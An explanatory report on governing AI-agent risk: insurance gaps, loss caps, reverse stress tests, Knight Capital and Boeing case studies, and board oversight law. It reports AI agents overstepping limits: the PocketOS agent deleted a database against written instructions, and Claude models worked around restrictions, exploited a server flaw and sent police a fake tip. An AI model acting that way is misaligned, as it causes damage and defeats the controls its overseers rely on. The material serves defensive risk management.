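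It isn't clear how many insurers have put the exclusions into effect. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, and regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests. The applicants include Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, though AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption, but the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusion forms didn't know how many insurers were using them. A firm has to read its own policy at each renewal to learn whether it excludes AI losses.

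W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer might therefore lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

### What insurers will cover

A small market for AI insurance is growing as the exclusions spread. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false output and poor performance. AIUC offers up to $50 million to firms whose agents pass an audit against its own standard, with further tests every quarter. Munich Re pays when a model performs worse than an agreed level. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers claims by third parties, such as one from a customer who lost money because of an AI system's mistake. AXA XL has added AI cover to a cyber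 policy, but only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative AI, not for those that use someone else's service.

Suppose all 20 units at the example firm fail and it loses $200 million. If insurance paid $50 million, the firm would be left with a loss of $150 million, the most it can absorb. If insurance paid only $25 million, the remaining loss would be $175 million and the firm would fail.

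The firm might not receive even the full $50 million, because policies often limit the payment for a single event as well as for the year. If the limit is $10 million per event and the insurer treats the shared failure as one event, it pays $10 million and the firm fails. If it treats the failure as 20 events, it pays the full $50 million. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

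Coverage also depends on the cause of the failure. Trout and colleagues write that insurers now control the risk of simultaneous claims with low coverage limits and exclusions, such as one for large outages at a model supplier. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the supplier's model more generally, at least for now. Under such a policy, the firm could insure against a mistake in one unit's settings but not against a model fault that hits all 20 units. It would also need detailed logs to prove which had happened.

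The supplier is unlikely to cover the difference. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the example firm paid $3 million a year under such terms, it could recover at most $3 million from the supplier.

Fenwick suggests that firms consider a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for losses that other insurers exclude. But the money is still the firm's own, so the captive doesn't increase the $150 million that the firm can absorb unless it buys cover from someone else.

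### Do the exclusions reflect measured risk?

An insurer's refusal to cover AI agents doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are dangerous, because the evidence suggests that most insurers haven't measured the danger. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and said that most of the answers reflected opinions instead of data. Insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI.

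Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI threats. They treat exclusion as a market response rather than a finding that a risk is uninsurable, because some companies cover the same threats that others exclude. They relied mostly on public descriptions, including marketing, so actual cover may be narrower than it looks. Even so, we would expect fewer insurers to sell cover for a risk they had all found unacceptable.

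Insurers have some evidence of growing losses. US lawsuits involving generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to data reported by both CSIS and Insurance Journal. But the increase started from a low base, and the data cover lawsuits rather than payments. Many of the cases concern copyright, patents or privacy, so they are of little use for estimating how often an agent will delete a database.

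Insurers can sometimes price a rare risk even when data are missing. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers, who relied heavily on engineers and site inspections, put serious accidents at about one per 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

Missing data probably explains much of the reluctance to insure a single firm's agents, but concentration among suppliers is a good reason for caution even with perfect data. An insurer that knew a model had exactly a 0.5% chance of failing would still need enough money to pay every customer at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one supplier's failure hits many insurers' customers. They consider this the only new insurability problem among the threats they studied, and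 their reasoning is sound.

The example firm therefore shouldn't raise its 1% estimate for scenario B just because an insurer excludes AI. The exclusion does mean that the firm would bear the loss itself, and the register should record that. If an insurer tests the agents, finds that one credential reaches the backups and asks for a higher premium, that is much better evidence about the probability.

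### Proposals for a public backstop

Governments have helped cover losses before when they looked too large for private insurers. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a scheme for nuclear accidents. Private insurers now cover about the first $500 million, nuclear operators jointly pay for the next $13 billion or so, and the government is the backstop beyond that. Britain set up Pool Re for terrorism losses in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States passed its Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

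CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Insurers and the AI industry would pay first, and the federal government would cover only catastrophic losses beyond what they could bear. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer, through which the companies that develop advanced models would insure one another.

Another idea is to sell catastrophe bonds. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds are expensive because the full sum has to be available from the start. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

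The best argument for preparing a backstop early is what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies, so builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, and major projects stopped. A large AI failure could lead insurers to withdraw in the same way, which would hurt even firms that the failure didn't directly affect.

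One objection to a government guarantee is that it encourages carelessness. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance scheme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it had this effect. They prefer the nuclear model because the industry pays before taxpayers do.

Nuclear power is also a much simpler case. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, as CSIS acknowledges, while firms have built AI models into millions of business processes. The law would have to define which failures count as one AI catastrophe, and unclear wording could delay payment for years. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued that the attack fell under an exclusion for acts of war. The dispute lasted until they settled in January 2024.

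Others doubt that a backstop is necessary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even an unused backstop can lead firms to take more risk, because it promises to rescue them.

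A backstop would do little for the example firm directly. If its 20 units failed because of a fault no other firm shared, the $200 million loss would fall entirely within the private layer. The firm would benefit only if the backstop made insurers willing to sell it a larger policy.

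## Setting limits on what an agent can lose, and monitoring between reviews

Insurance would probably pay only part of the loss in scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups. The firm can also cap the severity of the loss without knowing how likely the deletion is, which is useful when the 1% likelihood in the register is only a judgement.

### Capping the loss instead of estimating its probability

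In *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management*, published after the financial crisis, Taleb, Goldstein and Spitznagel (2009) say the first mistake is trying to manage "Black Swans" by predicting them. Black Swans are rare events that have a large impact and are almost impossible to forecast. The paper's general advice to managers is to look for the firm's weak points, consider what an extreme event would do to the firm, and prepare to withstand it. A manager can usually find out what would happen if the customer database disappeared, even if nobody can say how often that will happen.

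A cap also limits losses from causes that nobody has listed. A separate backup of a database helps whether an agent, an engineer or the cloud provider causes the loss, while an estimate of the agent's failure rate covers only the agent.

The argument has limits. Scenario B is not quite a Black Swan, because the firm has described it and its engineers can check whether the path exists. A firm also cannot afford to cap every conceivable loss, so it still needs rough probabilities to choose among safeguards. It needs them much less when deciding whether to cap a loss that would destroy it.

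Suppose the example firm keeps a separate backup and rehearses recovery often enough that the backup fails only 2% of the time, compared with the 10% assumed in earlier sections. When the backup works, a deletion costs $5 million to repair. The expected annual loss is then

1% × 2% × $200 million + 1% × 98% × $5 million = $40,000 + $49,000 = $89,000,

down from $2 million. This assumes that whatever deletes the database has no effect on the separate backup.

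| | Annual chance of losing $200 million | Annual chance of a $5 million repair | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate backup | 1 in 100 | None | $2 million |
| Separate backup, independent failures | 1 in 5,000 | 0.98% | $89,000 |
| One deletion in ten also destroys the separate backup | 1 in 850 | 0.88% | $280,000 |
| Every deletion also destroys the separate backup | 1 in 100 | None | $2 million |

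In the last row the firm has paid for a backup and gained nothing. Rehearsals wouldn't reveal the problem, because they mostly uncover ordinary faults such as a corrupt file or a missing password. Engineers have to check separately whether any login an agent could find also works on the backup.

Limits also cost money and hold up useful work. If a person spent one minute approving each of the agents' 10 million actions, at $60 an hour, the firm would pay $10 million a year to prevent an expected loss of $2 million. If it required approval only for actions that change more than 1,000 records at once, and there were 10,000 of those a year, spending ten minutes on each would cost $100,000. Other drawbacks are harder to predict. For example, a daily cap on refunds would delay money that the firm owes its customers after a product recall. An agent that maintains databases can't do much of its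 job if it can't delete anything, so delaying its deletions may suit the firm better than banning them.

### Turning risk appetite into limits

In its summary of the article by Taleb and colleagues, NC State advises executives to avoid risks outside their appetite. Software can't enforce a broad statement that the firm will not risk its survival for the sake of automation, so a board might state instead that no single agent failure may cost more than $75 million, the threshold suggested earlier for informing the board. Engineers can then build limits that keep the loss from any agent's failure below that figure.

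| Limit | Example | What could still go wrong | Work the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The payment system rejects agent refunds above $100,000 a day for the whole firm | Up to $100,000 a day until somebody notices | Some genuine refunds wait |
| Restricted permissions | Agents can change one customer's record at a time and cannot delete the database | Wrong changes to individual records | Staff make bulk changes |
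| Separately held backup | No login within an agent's reach works on it | A $5 million repair | Staff spend time on rehearsals |

The refund cap has to cover the whole firm. If each of the 20 business units had its own cap of $100,000 a day, a fault in the model they share could cost $2 million a day. The cap limits only the daily loss, so the total depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. With a firm-wide cap of $100,000 a day, a fault that reached the cap every day and went unnoticed for 72 days would cost $7.2 million.

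Each limit also has to be enforced by a system the agent doesn't control. PocketOS had told its agent in writing not to run destructive commands, and the agent ran one anyway.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, slightly more than the $440 million it first announced. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, which describe these steps:

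1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
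3. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop. From 212 small customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades.
5. Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

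Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It survived only because investors put in new money within days.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nothing stopped the trading when the account went over it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses grew too large, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

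By a rough calculation, an enforced limit could have held Knight's loss to about $140,000. Knight's final positions totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit, and it lost about 7% of their value. The estimate applies the same percentage to $2 million. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. The actual loss would have depended on how quickly the system could stop, but Knight would almost certainly have survived it.

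Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but according to the SEC they didn't consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Staff can't find a missing control by checking the ones that exist. If they had started from the largest loss the system could cause, they would have had to ask what would stop it.

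Knight's software was a conventional program, and engineers could later trace the fault through the code line by line, but they couldn't do it in 45 minutes. A fault in an AI model is usually harder to trace. A limit on the total position would have limited the loss without anyone understanding the cause.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already required such a limit in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. Most of the rule applied from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that stop any order from reaching the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that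 they comply with the rule.

The rule requires the broker to choose a threshold appropriate for its business, but not to estimate how often trading software fails. An examiner can still test whether the limit exists by asking the firm to submit an oversized order in a test system. The SEC could therefore identify exactly what Knight lacked, which would be much harder under a general standard such as ISO 31000.

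Knight didn't build the control even though the law required it. Its staff had concluded that the firm complied. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, because he didn't notice a drafting error in the certificate. The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule after the loss, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it. A broker could also satisfy the rule's wording by setting a threshold so high that it never stopped anything.

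None of the frameworks compared earlier requires a limit like this for AI agents. The example firm could adopt its own rule that no agent receives a permission until a separate system limits the largest loss the permission allows. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note on the case, lists another control that brokers should have, a way to halt a system that behaves abnormally. The example firm would also need to tell its staff when to use it. Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect, so they tried to repair the system while it was losing about $10 million a minute. If the example firm stopped its agents for an hour by mistake, its staff would have about 1,100 actions to catch up on, a small enough backlog that any engineer on duty could have the authority to stop the agents.

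### Relying on a person to step in

Firms often list "human oversight" as the control that prevents a disaster. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would prevent one on the 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and a faulty sensor could trigger it at the wrong time. In its safety assessments, Boeing assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions", according to findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator (Shepardson, 2019). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, which was one reason it rated the failure "major", a less severe category.

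Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had described the result as "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the test took place in 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing didn't tell the regulator or its customers about it. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

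Federal guidelines used the same four-second figure as Boeing. The NTSB was concerned that the guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction, and that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as the assessments assumed. It also pointed out that a real fault can set off several alarms at once. A pilot then has to work out which one matters before acting.

The same reasoning could lead a firm to understate scenario B in its risk register. If a manager writes that staff would notice a deletion and stop it after the first few records, the expected severity falls from $200 million to almost nothing, and the firm reports a small residual risk. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, less time than a professional test pilot needed to respond to a single fault in a simulator.

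Approval before an action is a stronger control because the system waits for an answer, but it still depends on what the approver knows. Someone who sees "delete unused storage" and thinks the storage belongs to a test system will approve the request. People also grow less careful after approving hundreds of harmless requests. The example firm could measure this by mixing a few dangerous requests, in a form that can't execute, into the 10,000 real ones each year. If staff approved three out of ten of these test requests, the firm should record in its register that human approval stops at most 70% of bad requests.

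### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test works backward from a firm's failure to what could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test estimates how much the firm would lose in a chosen event. UK regulators have required banks, insurers and some investment firms to run reverse stress tests since 2010, after a crisis in which many banks had tested themselves only against mild events.

The example firm fails if it loses more than $150 million in a year. Its staff would go through what the agents can do and look for every way they could cause a loss that large. Two examples are Scenario B and a fault in the shared model that costs 16 of the 20 business units $10 million each.

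The test also shows that wrong refunds (scenario A), which had looked harmless, could ruin the firm. If a fault turned each of the agents' 27,000 daily actions into a wrong $500 refund, the firm would lose $13.5 million a day and pass $150 million on the twelfth day, or sooner if the agents worked faster than usual. With the firm-wide cap of $100,000 a day, losing $150 million would take more than four years. Analysts who looked only at the usual 1,000 wrong refunds a year would have no reason to see the cap as protection against ruin.

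Earlier, each agent's owner had to write down the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow. A reverse stress test adds combinations of failures, such as modest failures in many units on the same day, but doesn't give their probability. Staff can also satisfy the requirement with a scenario so far-fetched that nobody feels obliged to act on it, so the firm should again accept only scenarios that could happen through routes that exist in its systems.

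### Impact tolerances

UK regulators also require banks, insurers and some other financial firms to set impact tolerances, under rules that took effect in March 2022. A firm first identifies its important business services, such as payments. For each one, it decides the most disruption it could tolerate, including a maximum length of time. It then has to show that it can stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, a requirement firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet.

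A risk appetite usually combines an event's likelihood with its severity. An impact tolerance assumes that the disruption has already happened, so a low probability doesn't excuse missing it. The example firm could require that customers be able to see and correct their records again within two days of any failure. If a rehearsed recovery from the separate backup takes five days, the firm has missed its tolerance, whether the chance of a deletion is 5% or 0.1%.

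The word "plausible" can still make the test depend on judgments of probability. Managers who consider the loss of the database and all its backups implausible would leave it out, and managers at PocketOS would probably have called it implausible in March 2026. A time limit also suits some failures better than others. If an agent quietly changed one record in every thousand, the service would keep running, and the firm would stay within its tolerance while its records became unreliable.

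### Quarterly reviews and failures that take seconds

Many firms review their risk registers once a quarter. Between reviews, the example firm's agents take 2.5 million actions. A quarterly review would have come too late to prevent the losses at Knight and PocketOS, but reviewers can still use it to check that the limits exist and that the last recovery rehearsal worked.

Slow discovery is a separate problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or fee to reach restricted data, and used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

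Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a fake tip written as if from someone who might have information. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Its website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator spent time on it.

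Anthropic itself judges the impact of all the cases it has found to be minimal, and nothing in the police account of the false tip contradicts this. For a firm with agents, the 72 days before discovery matter more than the harm, because an agent that can act wrongly for that long unnoticed could do much more damage with a different permission.

The case also shows a weakness in limits that list forbidden actions. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything its writer forgot stays blocked.

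Written instructions might not have been enough anyway. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from finishing a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when its login failed. A firm should therefore expect an agent to test its limits during ordinary work, even without an attacker.

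Anthropic responded by changing its training and turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The training changes may make the actions less likely, though the company will need time to find out. Turning off access immediately limits how severe they can be, but it also prevents any test that needs the live web.

Searching old records can take even longer. The fourth of the security incidents that Anthropic described in September dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check, an automated classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Knight's screen, by contrast,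 showed trades after they had happened. A classifier can miss things that a fixed limit would stop, so the firm should use it in addition to the limits.

### Indicators, near misses and reassessment

The share of correct actions would stay at 99.99% even after a fatal deletion, so the firm needs other key risk indicators for scenario B. It could track the conditions that make the deletion possible.

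| Indicator | Limit | Response when the firm exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Logins within an agent's reach that can delete the database | 0 | Stop the agent until engineers remove the login |
| Days since the last full recovery from the separate backup | 90 | Rehearse a recovery within a week |
| Blocked deletion attempts in a quarter | 6 | The owner looks for a change in the agents or their work |
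| Days between a breached limit and its discovery | 1 | Find out why nobody noticed |

The count of blocked attempts can easily miss a doubling in the rate of attempts. In the fault tree used earlier, agents wrongly try to delete the database ten times a year, or 2.5 times a quarter. If that rate stays the same, the firm will see seven or more attempts in about one quarter in 70, so false alarms will be rare. But if the rate doubles, the firm will still see fewer than seven in about three out of four quarters. Lowering the limit to four, so that five or more attempts raise an alarm, would catch a doubled rate more than half the time, with a false alarm in about one quarter in nine. The first indicator in the table doesn't have this problem, because a single dangerous login is enough to act on.

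Near misses are more informative if the firm records how many safeguards each one got past. The fault tree has three safeguards that each fail one time in ten. About one attempt a year should get past the first, and one a decade should get past the first two. If two attempts got past both in a single year, the estimate would be doubtful, because that should happen only about once in 200 years. The safeguards would probably be weaker than the firm thought, or share a cause of failure. However, a login that defeated all three together would produce no near misses, so the absence of near misses doesn't rule it out.

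Firms can also learn too little from their near misses. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise. The system used the data to quote prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed how that system worked and added a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't ask more broadly whether it could stop wrong orders from any system, whatever their cause. After every near miss, the example firm could require staff to work out what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed and which other agents could do the same thing.

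Some events should lead the firm to reopen a register entry at once. COSO advises updating the register when a model or its settings change, and the firm could add near misses that reached the last safeguard and serious failures at other companies. Without such triggers, a firm may change a system and not reassess its risks. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's stabiliser and let it operate in more flight conditions, but Aviation Week reports that the company didn't repeat the safety assessments for the new version.

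A review that depends on someone remembering it will be missed in a busy month. The firm could make every agent's permissions expire after 90 days, or as soon as the supplier changes the model, unless the owner has reviewed the entry and renewed them. Some agents would stop working because an owner was on holiday, but the firm would learn of the missed review the same day.

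## Reporting the risk to the board

A board can decide what to do about scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups, only if the register entry reaches the directors. Directors see a small part of what a firm knows about its risks, and staff may select, merge and summarise entries several times before a board meeting.

### From the register to a short list

Suppose the example firm's departments have 500 register entries between them and the board sees ten.

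Each department first decides which entries to pass on. If the technology department passes on only amber and red entries, it will leave out B, because B's score of 5 was green on the original heat map. It will pass on the supplier outage, which scored 9.

The chief technology officer might send B anyway. The risk function then merges entries that look alike, and B could end up grouped with the wrong refunds under "AI and automation errors". The refunds have a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, while the deletion has a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5. Averaging them gives 3 on each scale and a score of 9, so the board reads about a fairly likely, fairly costly problem that doesn't exist. Taking the higher score on each scale would be no better, because it gives 25, the score of a ruinous loss that happens almost every year.

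Many reports also show only residual risk, which is the risk left after controls. On the logarithmic scale suggested earlier, B scores 7. If staff record a separate backup that works nine times out of ten, the annual chance of the $200 million loss falls to 0.1% and B's score falls to 6, the same as the refunds and the outage. But if the agent's login also works on the backup, the score should have stayed at 7. A director who sees only the 6 can't tell whether the backup is really separate.

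If reports concentrate on what has changed since last quarter, the board might hear about B only once, when staff first add it to the register, because its rating may not move for years. Senior managers also edit the list before the board sees it, and some of them may have argued for using the agents.

Under the rule suggested earlier, every event above $75 million goes to the board whatever its probability. This avoids most of these cuts if the firm keeps a second list for such events. Nobody should merge or rescore the entries on that list. At the example firm, it would include B and a failure of the model that all 20 business units share. A manager could still keep an event off the list by estimating its cost at $70 million, so internal audit should check estimates just below $75 million.

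### What the law requires of directors

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has the best-known law on what boards must do to stay informed. Under the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to the board, and then to monitor it. They can be liable if they made no such effort, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its reports.

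Shareholders rarely win these cases. The judge in the original case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and gross negligence is not enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders who want to bring it usually have to show at the outset, with specific facts, that the board can't judge it impartially.

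*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, made directors' duty of oversight more demanding for "mission critical" risks. Directors can't leave it to managers to decide what to report about these risks. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and managers didn't pass on warnings they had received. The court treated food safety as mission critical for a company that makes food and allowed the claim to proceed.

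### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. The account below comes from the opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) and consists of the shareholders' allegations, which were based partly on Boeing's internal documents. The judge had to accept specific allegations as true at that stage, and the parties settled for $237.5 million before trial.

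Boeing had an ERM process much like the one the standards describe. Every year, it used its Enterprise Risk Visibility process to gather risks from all business units and pick out the top strategic, operational and compliance risks. The board's Audit Committee reviewed these and reported them to the full board. But the process focused mainly on production and finance, and no committee was responsible for airplane safety. Boeing's internal auditors used the same process to decide what to examine, so a risk missing from the ranking could easily go unaudited too.

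Engineers' safety concerns went to a separate Safety Review Board, run by middle managers, that had no way to report to the directors. Managers also knew of the internal analysis, described in the previous section, which found that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a software fix the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this. Few firms get such a clear estimate of a tail risk, but managers didn't brief the board on it. The chief executive told directors that the plane was safe. In December, three months before the second crash, the Audit Committee received a compliance update that did not list product safety as a risk for 2018. The committee discussed the first crash only as a supply-chain,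 factory and legal matter, in parts of five-minute slots.

The directors argued that they had followed the plane's progress through FAA certification. Zurn answered that meeting a regulator's requirements didn't show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. She allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. A board that cited its firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that it oversees agents would be making a similar argument.

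### Boeing and the door plug

As part of the settlement, Boeing set up an Aerospace Safety Committee. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026.

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a far more thorough system than the earlier one. The board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, though some meetings followed the blowout. The committee received risk register reports, accounts of recent safety incidents, and updates on a channel for employees' concerns. Heat maps appear in the opinion only as part of a plan to reduce debris left inside aircraft, so it is unclear whether the directors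 used them to rank risks.

The shareholders listed 95 pages of reports they considered red flags. The law firm Debevoise sets out the test in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). A red flag must reach the directors, clearly signal illegality or serious harm to the company, and be closely connected to the harm that follows, and the directors must consciously ignore it. Much of what the board received was about debris, unapproved parts, control of tools, and retaliation against staff who certified aircraft, which were unrelated to the causes of the blowout.

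The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To reach the rivets, Boeing's workers opened the door plug by removing four bolts, which nobody put back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work. The board had also received separate reports about defects in Spirit's fuselages, an inexperienced workforce and poor record-keeping. Each was a general problem that managers said they were working on. A fault tree that started from "an aircraft leaves the factory with a part unfastened" would have given staff a reason to connect these problems earlier, although the connection is easy to see in hindsight.

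Summarising may also have removed an important detail, the subject of each regulatory notice. The directors learned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. Some FAA actions since 2019 had concerned the policy on recording removed parts, the same kind of record that was missing for the door plug. But the shareholders had no specific evidence that the directors knew what the notices in their reports were about. A board that reads "three open regulatory notices" also needs the subject of each one to judge whether it matters.

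The two opinions suggest that a reporting system can satisfy the law and still miss the event. Zurn dismissed the second case because the shareholders had not pleaded specific facts that pointed to bad faith, and warned that their theory risked turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The legal test is whether directors made an honest effort to oversee the risk, so passing it doesn't show that their reports described the right one. The example firm's board could receive quarterly figures on refund errors, model accuracy and staff training for years, and probably meet its legal duty, without hearing of a login that can delete the database.

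### When agents would be mission-critical

Food safety was central to Blue Bell's business, and airplane safety was central to Boeing's. Regulators supervised both companies, and safety failures at both killed people. The court opinions in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases don't concern AI agents, so any prediction of how a court would treat such agents is partly a guess.

Whether a firm's agents are mission-critical probably depends more on what they can affect than on how many the firm has. A retailer could use thousands of agents to write product descriptions without any of them being mission-critical. One agent that can change prescriptions at a hospital group would be a much stronger candidate. At the example firm, losing the customer records would bring $60 million in legal penalties, leave customers unable to prove payments, and ruin the company. There is a good case that protecting those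 records is mission-critical. If so, the board would have to know that the agents could cause their loss.

Shareholders could still find it hard to sue over scenario B. Delaware courts distinguish legal compliance from ordinary business risk, and are very reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. Zurn cites a 2022 decision on the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The court treated how much effort a company spends on preventing crime by outsiders as a business decision when no law sets a standard. The court added that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk. Of B's $200 million, the $90 million in rebuilding costs and lost business and the $50 million in unprovable debts look like business losses. A lawsuit would probably have to focus on the laws behind the $60 million in penalties.

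Fear of being sued is therefore a weak reason for directors to study B. The firm would be better served by a stricter rule, under which the board treats agents as mission-critical whenever one could cause a loss the firm couldn't survive or serious harm to other people. The example firm meets that test today. It might not after engineers remove the dangerous login, but the board should then see regular evidence that the login is still gone.

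### How many boards oversee AI

Few US companies had disclosed board oversight of AI in their filings by the start of 2026. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 companies, or 8%, disclosed such oversight, and 9% disclosed an AI policy. Filings are the best source on this because a company can face legal consequences for a false statement in them.

Large companies are more likely to disclose that their boards oversee AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that explicitly named AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025, according to ISS figures in JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) reports that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025. Of those companies, 63% assigned oversight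 to a committee and 37% to the full board. The two reviews may have counted different things as oversight, and a board can oversee AI without disclosing it.

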